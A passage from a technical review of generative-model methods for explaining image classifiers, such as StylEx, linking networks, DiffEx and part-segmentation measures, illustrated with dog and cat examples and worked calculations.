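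However, ordinary GAN training doesn't involve the classifier that researchers want to explain, so the generator may have a coordinate for something that doesn't affect the classifier's output and lack one for a detail that does.

### A generator trained for one classifier

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, solved this problem by training a StyleGAN2 to explain one particular classifier. Their system, StylEx, adds an encoder $E$, which turns a photograph $x$ into a code. The generator receives this code together with the classifier's output $C(x)$ and redraws the photograph as $x'$. Training adjusts the encoder, generator and discriminator to minimise the sum of four losses:

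$$L = L_{adv} + L_{reg} + L_{rec} + L_{cls}.$$

The adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ makes the pictures realistic, and $L_{reg}$ is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the latent space smooth. The reconstruction loss makes the redrawn picture resemble the original in its pixels, in a measure of perceived similarity called LPIPS, and in its code:

$$L_{rec} = \lVert x'-x\rVert_1 + \mathrm{LPIPS}(x',x) + \lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert_1.$$

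The classifier loss, $L_{cls} = D_{KL}[C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)]$, measures how much the classifier's probabilities for the new picture differ from those for the original. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss is about 0.31, even if the two pictures look almost identical. The generator therefore has to reproduce small details that matter to the classifier.

A search called AttFind then looks for the style coordinates that affect the classifier most. For the class "dog", it starts with pictures that the classifier doesn't label as dogs. It moves each style coordinate up and down in each picture and records how much the dog score changes. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, removes the pictures in which this change raised the score by more than a set threshold, and repeats the search on the rest. It stops when no pictures are left or it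 has found the required number of attributes.

An invented example with four cat pictures and a threshold of 2 shows why the removal step matters.

| Change | Dog score, pictures 1 and 2 | Dog score, pictures 3 and 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears droop | +3.0 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| Ears lengthen | +2.6 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| Snout lengthens | +0.2 | +2.4 | +1.3 |

AttFind first selects drooping ears and removes pictures 1 and 2. A longer snout has the largest effect in the other two pictures, so AttFind selects it next and removes them too. No pictures are then left, so AttFind never selects ear length, although ear length has a larger average effect than snout length. The search is good at finding attributes that explain different pictures, but the classifier may also use properties that the search doesn't select.

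### Pointed ears among the top attributes

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs. The top attributes included an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or dropped ears. Nobody had programmed StylEx to look for ears, and people named the attributes only after StylEx had found them.

Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the attributes by showing them two animations of the same attribute changing in different pictures, then asking which of two further animations showed that attribute. For cats and dogs, participants were right 93.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 65% of the time with a baseline method that used an ordinary StyleGAN2 and picked the coordinates whose values differed most between the two classes.

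Other participants described each change in one to four words. For every StylEx coordinate except one, all the descriptions had a word in common. This was true of fewer than half of the baseline's coordinates.

However, as in the earlier matching tests, people could recognise a change that combined several properties, such as more pointed ears with shorter fur.

Lang and colleagues also counted how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's answer. For cats and dogs, this worked in only 25% of the pictures, and they needed 40 attributes to reach 94%. They say this is because the two animals look so different. So pointed ears affected the classifier's output, but its decision usually depended on many other things. The matching test covered only the top six coordinates, so it did not show whether people would recognise most of the 40.

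### A link to a ready-made generator

StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier, and it doesn't show what individual units in the classifier do. Wehrheim and colleagues instead leave the generator and classifier unchanged and fit a map between them, called a linking network. Their generator is StyleGAN-XL, a version of StyleGAN that can generate images of all the ImageNet categories from a single latent space.

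For each of several categories, StyleGAN-XL draws 5,000 pictures that the classifier labels correctly. The program already has the code $w$ of each picture, and it runs the picture through ResNet-50 to get the 2,048 activations $r$. It then uses linear regression to find the table of weights $A$ and the constants $b$ that minimise

$$\sum \lVert w - (Ar+b)\rVert^2.$$

This step needs no labels for ears or fur. It also takes little computation compared with training a generator.

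A linear map might not have worked, so Wehrheim and colleagues first checked whether the two spaces have a similar structure, using random sets of five ImageNet categories. A clustering program separated the categories about equally well in both spaces, and pictures close together in one space tended to be close together in the other.

They then tested the link on new generated pictures by going through a full cycle:

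$$w \to \text{picture} \to r \to \tilde w \to \text{new picture}.$$

The new pictures looked very similar to the originals, and the recovered codes $\tilde w$ were much closer to the original codes than those of randomly chosen pictures. However, this tests the picture as a whole. The ear of 1,414 pixels from the earlier example would cover less than 3% of a 224-by-224 picture, so the link could get the ear's tip wrong with little effect on the overall error.

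In the *Supplementary Material*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube replace the regression with small neural networks that can also learn curved relationships. One of these networks also had to match the ten directions in which the codes vary most. Neither did noticeably better than the linear link for ResNet-50, AlexNet or IP-IRM, a variant of ResNet-50 designed to keep different properties separate. The nonlinear links did give better results for DenseNet-201, another CNN. The researchers also linked classifiers of gender and ethnicity to a StyleGAN-XL trained on a different collection of faces.

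To see what a unit has learned, Wehrheim and colleagues take the network's activations for a generated picture and vary that unit's activation from the lowest to the highest value observed. A link between the network and the image generator, StyleGAN-XL, converts each altered set of activations into a code, from which StyleGAN-XL generates a picture. A program can then compare the pictures in this short sequence by tracking points or measuring labelled parts.

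### What a linear link can show

The linear link is $f(r) = Ar + b$. If $e_i$ is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, raising unit $i$ by $d$ gives

$$f(r + d\,e_i) = Ar + b + d\,Ae_i = f(r) + d\,a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is column $i$ of $A$. The shift $d\,a_i$ doesn't depend on $r$, so it is the same for every picture, whether of a Chihuahua or a Border Collie.

The visible change can still differ, because the generator isn't linear. The supplement describes a unit that changes the size of the cap in three kinds of fungi but mainly its colour in a fourth, the stinkhorn. However, the same visible effect in several breeds is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it may seem, because a linear link produces the same shift for every breed.

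The column $a_i$ is also a set of regression coefficients. It describes how the codes differ between pictures that differ in unit $i$ but match in all other units. If two units nearly always rise and fall together, there are few such pictures, and the regression has little data for separating the two units' effects.

Suppose a code consists of a single number, the pointedness $p$ of the ears, and the activations $r_1$ and $r_2$ of units 1 and 2 both equal $p$ in every picture. Any link $a_1r_1 + a_2r_2$ with $a_1 + a_2 = 1$ then recovers every code perfectly. A researcher starts with a picture whose pointedness is 0.3 and raises $r_1$ from 0.3 to 0.5.

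| Link | Pointedness drawn | Unit 1 in the new picture | Unit 2 in the new picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $0.5r_1 + 0.5r_2$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $2r_1 - r_2$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $r_2$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All four links pass the full-cycle test, but they give different impressions of unit 1. With the last link, unit 1 appears unrelated to ears. Real units are rarely identical, so one set of coefficients usually fits the data best. But the more closely two units are correlated, the more their coefficients depend on small chance variations in the sample.

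Running the new picture through the classifier would reveal the problem. A program could draw one picture from $f(r)$ and another from $f(r + d\,e_i)$, feed both to the classifier and subtract the first picture's activations from the second's. Ideally, unit $i$ would rise by $d$ and the other units would stay the same. The first picture should come from $f(r)$ because using the original would make the link's reconstruction errors look like effects of the unit.

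Even a perfect link would fail this test for many units. StyleGAN codes normally have 512 coordinates, so they cannot control 2,048 activations independently. Suppose that a small change $\Delta w$ in the code changes the activations by $B\,\Delta w$. A link that recovers every code perfectly has $AB = I$, the identity matrix. Raising unit $i$ by $d$ then changes its activation in the new picture by $d\,(BA)_{ii}$. The average of these factors over all units is

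$$\frac{1}{2048}\sum_i (BA)_{ii} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(BA)}{2048} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(AB)}{2048} = \frac{512}{2048} = \frac14.$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is the same for $AB$ and $BA$. So a unit would rise on average by only a quarter of the intended amount, even though the link passes the full-cycle test perfectly. Other units would also change.

Wehrheim and colleagues feed the altered pictures back into the classifier to see how the class probabilities change. For counterfactual images, which change the picture as little as possible to get a different answer, they also run the new activations through the full cycle and report only the changes that remain afterwards. But for single units, they don't report whether the unit's activation rose as intended. If the ears become more pointed when a unit's activation goes up, there is good reason to suspect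 that the unit encodes pointed ears, but it may only be correlated with other units that do.

The method also works only with generated pictures so far. Wehrheim and colleagues assume that CNNs use many of the features a GAN can generate. They report that the method doesn't work for vision transformers, which encode information by region, because W-space doesn't separate the regions of a picture.

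### Is joint training worth the cost?

Lang and colleagues repeated their search with an ordinary StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier. The table shows how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's answer.

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age of faces | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
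| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Healthy and diseased retinas | 0% | 100% |

Joint training made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas, because the ordinary generator produced only healthy retinas. A linking network could not have fixed this, since it can only select from the images the generator can produce.

A link is more likely for dog breeds, because StyleGAN-XL and ResNet-50 were trained on the same categories. Still, the result for wild cats suggests that a generator can draw convincing animals without having good controls for the details that a classifier uses to tell them apart.

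Joint training takes much more computation. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that training even an ordinary StyleGAN2 on animal pictures took about 140 hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI computations. With StylEx, researchers would have to train a separate generator for each classifier they wanted to compare.

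The generator may also learn to influence the classifier in ways that people can't see. The classifier loss rewards any detail that restores the original output, whether visible or not. The 100% for retinas therefore shows that the generator could control the classifier's output, but not that its pictures explain the disease. Lang and colleagues report that the top attributes match known signs of disease, but their user studies didn't include retinas.

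### Edits from written descriptions

More recent methods often use diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a written description. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) presents DiffEx, which uses a diffusion model to explain classifiers without training anything new. DiffEx first uses a model that handles both text and images to list possible attributes in groups and subgroups. Stable Diffusion XL, a public diffusion model, then adds each attribute to a set of pictures, and the program averages the classifier's scores.

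To save time, DiffEx starts with broad groups such as "mouth features" and keeps only those with the highest scores. It then tests their subtypes and keeps only those that score higher than their group. This search could miss ear shape. If pointed ears raise the score and floppy ears lower it, a general edit of the ears may barely change the score, in which case DiffEx would never test the two shapes separately.

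DiffEx listed ten attributes for a cat-and-dog classifier, including pointed ears, fur pattern and collars. A collar made the classifier more likely to output "dog". The top StylEx attributes for cats and dogs had included dropped and pointed ears, but not fur pattern or collars.

In a study with 35 participants, people saw an original and an edited picture of a bird and chose which of four attributes best explained the edit. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx and 76.5% with StylEx. But only the DiffEx pictures came with the name of the attribute, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method's pictures were clearer. Other participants rated how well the bird edits avoided unrelated changes, giving an average of 3.2 out of 5. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that such changes might affect the classifier's scores.

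DiffEx explains only the classifier's final answer, but diffusion models can also show what individual units respond to. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate pictures that strongly activate chosen units. These pictures show what activates a unit strongly, but not how a given picture would change if the unit's activation rose slightly. For a unit that responds to pointed ears, the search might produce a picture of a whole husky.

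*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) comes closer to what the linking network does. It trains a diffusion model to draw pictures that match a classifier's late feature maps, including the positions that ResNet-50 discards when it averages each map. The method also works with SwinV2, a vision transformer. Since the mapping is probabilistic, the same activations can give several pictures. If some had pointed ears and others round ones, the activations might not encode ear shape, or the diffusion model might be failing to use that information. A linear link always gives the same code for the same activations, so it doesn't show this uncertainty.

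### Small steps from cat to dog

Other recent methods keep a GAN but change how a program moves through its latent space. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, use a technique called flow matching. They train a network $v$ to predict the direction from random noise $z_0$ to the code $z_1$ of a picture that the classifier assigns to class $c$. At a random point $z$ on the way, the training loss is

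$$\lVert v(t,z,c) - (z_1-z_0)\rVert^2,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the code. To turn a cat into a dog, the program first follows the directions for "cat" backwards, which removes information about the class but keeps other features, such as the pose. It then follows the directions for "dog" forwards. It does this in small steps and checks the classifier's answer after each one.

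The method requires only the classifier's answers, not its gradients, so a person could take the classifier's place. Cao and colleagues tested this idea on faces generated by StyleGAN3, using CLIP in place of a person to judge whether each face was smiling. Five steps produced the intended answer in 71% of cases and twenty steps in 99%, but twenty steps also changed the faces more.

A second version, which Cao and colleagues call "reliable", keeps editing the image after the classifier's prediction has changed, to make it a better example of the new class. They tested both versions on a galaxy classifier trained on only 20% of the available data. Adding the ordinary counterfactual images to its training data lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. This suggests that many of the ordinary images had changed the classifier's prediction without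 showing the other type of galaxy.

The reliable version is therefore more useful for improving a classifier, but it can mislead as an explanation. Shorter fur might be enough to change a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog", but the reliable version might also make the ears droop. Someone looking at the final picture could wrongly conclude that the classifier needed both changes.

Zaher and colleagues looked for more natural transitions between classes. Their program starts with a path of codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$ from the original picture to a real example of the target class. It then adjusts the path to minimise

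$$\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\big\rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is the generator, $\delta t = 1/T$, and $h_k$ gives the activations of layer $k$ in a separate network trained to resist adversarial examples. The weights $w_k$ stop large layers from dominating. This makes the pictures change gradually in ways that matter to the robust network, whose responses tend to match human perception better. In a second phase, the program moves the end of the path closer to the original picture while keeping the classifier's answer in the target class.

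On animal pictures, this method and four older ones each changed the classifier's answer in 92–98% of cases. But many of the older methods' pictures were adversarial examples, with no convincing change of species. Zaher and colleagues measured this with a score that is positive if a picture lies among real examples of the target class in a robust network's feature space. The older method that changed the answer most often, in 98% of cases, averaged −0.48, while the new method changed it in 95% of cases and averaged 0.74. The score somewhat favours the new method, which also uses robust features to choose its pictures. Even so, the results show that changing the classifier's answer often is poor evidence that a method's pictures explain the classifier's decisions.

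In the new method's pictures, the shape of the ears and muzzle and the texture of the fur changed, while the pose, lighting and background stayed much the same. The pictures convincingly turn a cat into a dog, but they don't show how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answer, because the ears, muzzle and fur all change together.

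## How are the changes in the generated images measured?

When a generated dog's ears, muzzle and fur all change at once, a program has to measure each change separately before anyone can compare them. Wehrheim and colleagues use two procedures, both of which start from the original picture $I_o$ and the picture $I_p$ that StyleGAN-XL generates after a change to one of the classifier's units. The unsupervised procedure needs no labels and tracks where points on the dog have moved. The supervised procedure learns from hand-labelled examples to find parts such as the ears, then computes each part's size, shading and shape.

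### Matching points

To match points between the two pictures, Wehrheim and colleagues use a program that Revaud, Leroy and colleagues (2022) introduced in *PUMP*. Its network describes each pixel and its surroundings with a vector of 128 numbers, called a descriptor. Every descriptor has length 1, so the dot product of two descriptors is at most 1, and a value near 1 means that the two places look alike.

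Single pixels are easy to confuse because fur looks similar in many places, so PUMP compares larger and larger patches. It starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, then computes the similarity of two 8-by-8 patches by averaging the similarities of the four smaller patches inside them. Before averaging, it lets each smaller patch shift slightly to where it matches best, so an ear can still match if it has bent a little. It then raises the average to the power of 1.5, which makes good matches stand out more from poor ones, and repeats these steps for the next size.

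Suppose a patch on a dog's head contains two pieces of plain fur and two pieces of the ear's edge. At the right place in the other picture, the four similarities are 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.85. At a wrong place, the fur matches just as well but the edge doesn't, so the similarities are 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.525. Raising these averages to the power of 1.5 gives scores of 0.78 and 0.38.

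Revaud and colleagues trained the network on two kinds of picture pairs. They made half of the pairs by rotating, rescaling, distorting and recolouring a photograph, so they knew the correct match for every pixel. The other half came from 150,000 pairs of photographs of famous landmarks, with no information about which pixels match. For these, the training rewards descriptors that give each large patch a single clear match. If $\bar C_{pq}$ is the share of patch $p$'s total similarity that falls on place $q$, the training maximises the average of

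$$\sum_q \bar C_{pq}^2.$$

This sum is 1 if all the similarity falls on one place and 1/4 if it is spread evenly over four. In one difficult pair of photographs with different lighting, adding this rule raised correct matches from 16 to 38 and cut false ones from 7 to 2.

A landmark keeps its shape from one photograph to the next, but a dog's shape changes when its ears get larger. Wehrheim and colleagues don't report how accurately PUMP matches points on generated dogs.

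### Removing shift, rotation and zoom

Changing a unit may move the whole dog or make it larger, and these movements can hide a small change in the ears. Wehrheim and colleagues therefore use the matches to compute an affine transformation, which sends each point $(x', y')$ of the changed picture to

$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\ y\end{pmatrix} = M\begin{pmatrix}x'\\ y'\end{pmatrix} + t.$$

The table $M$ contains four numbers, and the shift $t$ contains two. After the transformation is applied to $I_p$, PUMP runs a second time. The remaining displacements form a field of arrows showing which areas of the dog have moved, how far and in which direction.

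In the following invented example, the changed picture shows the dog 10% larger and 5 pixels further to the right, and its ears have also grown. The coordinates are in pixels, with the origin midway between the dog's eyes in the original picture.

| Point | Original | Changed picture | After alignment | Remaining movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | (0, −20) | (5, −22) | (0, −20) | none |
| Left eye | (−20, 0) | (−17, 0) | (−20, 0) | none |
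| Right eye | (20, 0) | (27, 0) | (20, 0) | none |
| Left ear tip | (−20, 40) | (−17, 55) | (−20, 50) | 10 up |
| Right ear tip | (20, 40) | (27, 55) | (20, 50) | 10 up |

Three points that don't lie on one line determine an affine transformation. In this example, the nose and two eyes give $x = (x'-5)/1.1$ and $y = y'/1.1$. After this transformation is applied, the only remaining change is the growth of the ears.

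The result changes if the program fits the transformation to all five points by least squares. An affine transformation can also stretch a picture in one direction, so the fit treats the longer ears mostly as a vertical stretch of the whole picture and undoes it. The ear tips then appear to have moved up by only 0.4 pixels, the nose up by 1.9 and the eyes down by 1.4. With thousands of matches across the picture, the ears have much less influence on the fit, and a fitting method that ignores outliers would reduce it further. But if a unit makes the whole dog slimmer, the alignment may remove much of the effect.

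The transformation also measures how far the whole picture has shifted or turned. In their supplement, Wehrheim and colleagues describe one unit that tends to move the dog towards the lower right and two others that have no consistent effect on its position.

Each picture in a sequence is aligned with the one before it, and these alignments are combined to link it back to the first. Neighbouring pictures differ only slightly, which makes them easier to match, but errors can accumulate. If each of ten alignments is off by half a pixel in the same direction, the last picture ends up five pixels out of place.

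### What the arrows miss

The arrows are not labelled with the change they represent. An upward arrow at the tip of an ear may mean that the ear has become longer, more upright or more sharply pointed, so a person has to look at the picture to tell which. Wehrheim and colleagues describe the procedure as an aid to visual inspection. A program could add up the lengths of the arrows and list the units that cause the most movement, but it would need part labels to report that the movement was in the ears.

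A change of colour may produce no arrows. If a black ear turns brown, its tip and edges stay in place. PUMP's training included pictures with altered colours, so the program should match the black ear to the brown one and find no movement.

PUMP's results are harder to predict when texture changes. If a straight coat becomes curly, the new curls have no counterparts in the original picture. Revaud and colleagues acknowledge that a pixel may have no unique match in a plain or repetitive pattern, or after a severe change in appearance. PUMP might match the curls by their position on the body, producing no arrows, or to unrelated tufts, producing arrows in random directions. Neither result would measure how curly the coat has become. The same problem arises when a mouth opens and shows a previously hidden tongue.

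The unsupervised procedure is therefore better suited to ear shape than to fur type.

### Finding parts from a few labelled pictures

In the supervised procedure, people first mark the parts of a dog in a small number of generated pictures. Wehrheim and colleagues labelled five pictures for each of five dog breeds, 25 in total, using nine labels: nose, snout, eyes, ears, tongue, head, body, legs and tail. They then trained a small network on these pictures to predict segmentation masks for new ones.

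So few examples are enough because the network doesn't start from the colours of the pixels. It uses the activations inside the image generator, an idea from Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn (2021), in *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation*. A generator draws a picture in layers, from coarse to fine, and each layer produces maps of activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The program enlarges all the maps to the same size, written $U(a_i)$ below, and stacks them:

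$$F = U(a_1)\oplus U(a_2)\oplus\dots\oplus U(a_n).$$

Every pixel has a long list of numbers that records how the generator produced it. The generator computes ear pixels differently from nose pixels, so a small network can learn from a few examples to tell them apart.

Tritrong and colleagues tested how easily a network can extract this information. Trained on one labelled face, a linear classifier that processed each pixel separately reached an IoU of 74.0%, compared with 77.9% for their largest network. These figures are averages over ten labels, including the background, weighted by how many pixels each label covers. An ordinary segmentation network needed about 150 labelled faces to match their results with one, and about 500 to match their results with ten.

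The IoU differs greatly between parts, which can't be seen from the averages. The table shows the IoU for some parts after training on ten labelled faces. For the second column, Tritrong and colleagues used the first network to label 5,000 generated pictures, then trained an ordinary segmentation network on those pictures so that it could segment photographs directly.

| Part | From generator activations | Directly from the photograph |
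|---|---|---|
| Face | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Mouth | 84.6% | 86.5% |
| Nose | 82.9% | 84.6% |
| Hair | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Eyes | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| Eyebrows | 63.1% | 68.2% |
| Ears | 27.0% | 37.3% |
| Clothes | 23.6% | 15.5% |

Ears scored far lower than eyes and eyebrows, which are also small, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Hair often covers human ears, which may have contributed to the low score. Because the ears cover few pixels, their poor score hardly lowered the weighted average, which was 85.2% for the first network.

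Horses were harder than faces because they stand, jump and turn in many ways. With only one labelled horse, the network often included the rider, but a few more labels improved the results a lot. Dogs also vary in pose, but their ears are usually easier to see than human ears, so neither the horse results nor the face results predict how well the method finds a dog's ears.

The networks also differ. Tritrong and colleagues' main network has eight convolutional layers after an initial step that shortens the lists, and they trained it for 1,000 passes through the labelled pictures. Wehrheim and colleagues use three layers and 100 passes. To save computation, they also take activations from only every second layer of the generator and predict masks of 128 by 128 pixels instead of 256 by 256. In supplementary tests on faces, Tritrong (2021) found that using only the generator's middle layers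 worked slightly better than using all of them, while the coarsest layers did worst.

### Forty-five numbers per dog

The program computes the five measures, from area to angle, for each of the nine parts in a mask, which gives the 45 numbers. The supplement lists seven labels for birds and two for fungi, cap and stem, so the same measures would give 35 numbers for a bird and 10 for a fungus. Subtracting the numbers for $I_o$ from those for $I_p$ shows how much each measure changed.

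Some of the measurements depend on choices that the paper doesn't explain. For example, a dog has two ears but gets only one value for ear eccentricity. Wehrheim and colleagues write that they fit an ellipse to each segmented "component", which could mean each ear or everything labelled "ears". Two upright ears with semi-axes of 17 and 8.5 pixels, about the size that the earlier example ear would have in a 128-pixel mask, each have an eccentricity of 0.87. If their centres are 40 pixels apart, a single ellipse fitted to both is wider than it is tall and has an eccentricity of 0.91. Moving the ears 10 pixels closer together lowers this to 0.84, although neither ear has changed shape.

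The paper and its supplement also give no formula for entropy, which they describe only as "smoothness". If the program applies the standard formula to the pixels of one part, the result depends partly on the part's size. An eye of 28 pixels can show at most 28 brightness levels, so its entropy can't exceed 4.8 bits. An eye of 50 pixels can reach 5.6 bits, so an eye may gain entropy just by getting larger. If the program instead blackens everything outside the part and calculates the entropy of the whole picture, size has a much stronger effect, because most of the picture is black and the entropy depends mainly on the fraction that isn't black.

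The measures also affect each other because every pixel has only one label. If the ears grow by 100 pixels and 40 of those used to belong to the head, the head's area falls by 40 pixels even though the skull looks the same. Someone also had to decide where the snout ends and the head begins, and Tritrong and colleagues note that neighbouring parts sometimes have no visible boundary.

Fur isn't one of the nine labels, so it affects the measurements mainly through the luminance and entropy of the parts it covers, such as the head, body and legs. A thicker coat may also increase the area of the body, but so would a heavier build. In the supplement's examples for the head, some units rank high for changes in both luminance and entropy. But the unit with the largest change in entropy makes the colour of the head much smoother and hardly affects its luminance. Entropy therefore adds some information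 about the coat, although it still mixes texture with colour.

### Checking the masks

To check the masks, Wehrheim and colleagues labelled another five pictures per class and computed the IoU between their labels and the predicted ones. The masks for fungi were especially good. For dogs and birds, the IoU seemed higher for parts that were large or appeared often. Most errors were at the borders.

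Border errors can explain some of the difference between large and small parts. Suppose the program draws every part as an ellipse whose semi-axes are one pixel too long. The table shows the resulting IoU and how much the part's measured brightness changes if the surroundings brighten by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the part itself stays the same.

| Part | True semi-axes in pixels | IoU | False change in brightness |
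|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Ear | 17 and 8.5 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Body | 40 and 25 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

An error of the same width lowers the IoU by nearly half for an eye but hardly changes it for the body. A low IoU for eyes therefore doesn't mean that the program looks for them in the wrong place.

Wehrheim and colleagues reply that border errors matter little, because the method measures changes and the errors cancel if they are the same in every picture of a sequence. This is correct for area. If an ear grows from 450 to 550 pixels and the mask always misses 40 of them, the measured area still rises by 100, from 410 to 510. In many cases the errors also largely cancel for eccentricity. If an ear's shorter semi-axis grows from 8.5 to 12 pixels while the longer one stays at 17, its eccentricity falls by 0.16, whether or not the mask is one pixel too large all round.

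This method doesn't work as well for luminance. In the table, the eye's mask is the same before and after the change, yet the eye appears to get brighter because part of the mask covers the surrounding fur. A unit that lightens only the fur on the head would therefore also seem to lighten the eyes.

The errors may also change along a sequence. Suppose an ear gradually takes on the colour of the background. Its edge becomes harder to find, and the mask might shrink from 440 to 400 pixels while the ear stays the same size. The program would then record a change in colour as a change in ear size, although the measurements should keep ear shape and fur colour separate.

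The paper also argues that averaging over many generated pictures reduces the effect of imprecise masks. Averaging over 100 pictures cuts random errors to about a tenth if they are independent across pictures. But if the masks miss 40 pixels of most ears as the ears fade into the background, the average misses about 40 as well. A researcher could detect such errors by labelling the first and last pictures of some sequences by hand and comparing the true changes with the measured ones. The reported validation compares masks for single pictures, so it doesn't test whether the errors stay the same when a unit's activation changes.

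### Do the measures match what people see?

Even a perfect mask doesn't make eccentricity a good measure of ear shape. The triangular and rounded ears in the earlier example had the same area and eccentricity, so the program would find no difference between them even if each mask matched its ear exactly (an IoU of 1).

Researchers could test a measure by showing people pairs of generated dogs and asking which has the more pointed ears, as Parikh and Grauman did for other attributes. They could then count how often the dog that people chose also had the higher eccentricity. The same test with curly coats would show whether entropy is useful for measuring fur type. Wehrheim and colleagues don't report such a test. Their supplement shows pictures for the units with the largest changes in ear eccentricity, and the ears visibly change, but these are selected examples that nobody rated.

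People chose the nine labels and the five measures, and the results depend on those choices. With a label for the tip of the ear, for example, the program could measure the tip separately. The researchers' institute in Frankfurt, FIAS (2025), nevertheless described the automated framework as "bias-free". The program does apply the same formulas to every picture, which people inspecting thousands of pictures would struggle to do.

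### Are fine labels still scarce?

Wehrheim and colleagues labelled their own pictures because, in 2024, they knew of no large segmentation dataset with as much detail. They found that the network trained on five breeds also worked for other breeds, so they didn't need to label pictures of each new one.

Newer tools can reduce the work further. With a text-prompted segmentation program like the one in ConEx, a researcher could use "wavy fur" as the prompt, although the resulting mask would show where the wavy fur is and not how wavy it is. If a unit makes floppy ears stand up, a program prompted with "floppy ears" may stop finding them halfway through the sequence, so "ears" would be a safer prompt.

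Researchers may not need a generator's activations to learn from a few labels. *GANORCON* (Saha, 2021) compared them with features from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar descriptions to altered versions of the same picture. In standard tests with few labelled examples, the generator-based method had no significant advantage. A small segmentation network could instead use pixel descriptions from DINOv2, a newer general-purpose image network that FaCT's consistency score also uses. The segmentation network would then also work on real photographs. The same descriptions could help to match points between pictures.

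None of these results shows how accurate the mask of a dog's ear is across a sequence of generated pictures. A researcher who replaced Wehrheim and colleagues' segmentation network with a newer one would still have to label some of those pictures by hand to check whether the measured changes had become more accurate.

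## What do the measurements say about units and decisions?

Wehrheim and colleagues used their part measurements to study how ResNet-50 represents five dog breeds: Chihuahua, pug, Weimaraner, schnauzer and Border Collie. They chose dogs because the breeds share many features but differ in details such as fur colour and ear shape. For each breed, they varied each of the network's 2,048 units in 100 generated pictures and measured which parts of the dog changed and how much the classifier's output changed.

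### How many parts does a unit change?

For each unit and part, the program takes the median change over the 100 pictures. For one measure, such as area, this gives a list $x$ of $k = 9$ numbers, one per label. The label sparsity of the list is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sqrt{k} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{k}-1},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the changes without their signs, and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

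| Change | $\lVert x\rVert_1$ | $\lVert x\rVert_2$ | Label sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the ears, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in all nine parts | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 in the ears, 0.4 in the head, 0.2 in the snout | 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The score depends only on the proportions between the changes. If only the ears' area changes, the score is 1 whether they grow by one pixel or double in size. Random effects don't score 0 on average. Nine independent changes drawn from the same normal distribution average about 0.27. Because each pixel has only one label, a unit that affects only the ears can score less than 1. If the ears gain 100 pixels and take 40 of them from the head, the score is 0.85.

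Large parts also distort the score. Suppose the body covers eight times as many pixels as each of the other parts, and a unit enlarges every part of the dog by the same 10%. The body gains eight times as many pixels as any other part, so the score is 0.56.

The problem gets worse if a program pools all 45 measures, because area is in pixels, angle in degrees and entropy in bits. Suppose a unit makes each of the nine parts 100 pixels larger and lightens the head by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If area is measured in pixels, the change in brightness hardly counts and the label sparsity is 0.65. If area is measured as a fraction of the 128-by-128 mask, the change in brightness far outweighs the changes in area and the label sparsity is 0.95. Dividing each measure by its typical variation would remove the dependence on pixels and degrees, but someone would still have to decide what counts as typical.

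Wehrheim and colleagues use only area in their main result, which avoids mixing units of measurement. Most units had low or moderate label sparsity, but a few, including those for longer legs, larger eyes and longer ears, had very high values. The distribution also differed between breeds.

The researchers then arranged all the units on a flat map, with units that caused similar changes in area close together, and coloured each by the part it changed most. Units for the legs and the body occupied separate regions, while those for the snout, ears and head overlapped. A clustering program also found some groups of units that changed one part and others that changed several. Some of the overlap on the map may come from the masks, since the snout and ears border the head.

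### Selective units, shared features

The paper concludes that single units can encode "meaningful, partially disentangled features". Disentangled means that changing one unit changes only one concept. But in their supplement, Wehrheim and colleagues write that several units may represent a feature together, rather than single units each encoding a feature strongly. Their evidence is that, for each measure, the changes caused by the 2,048 units roughly follow a normal distribution. Most units have small effects, and there is no separate group with large ones.

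Both statements can be true. If 200 units each change only the ears, each has a label sparsity of 1, but the network has no single ear unit. Label sparsity describes how one unit's effect is spread over the parts, while the supplement's distributions describe how a change is spread over the units.

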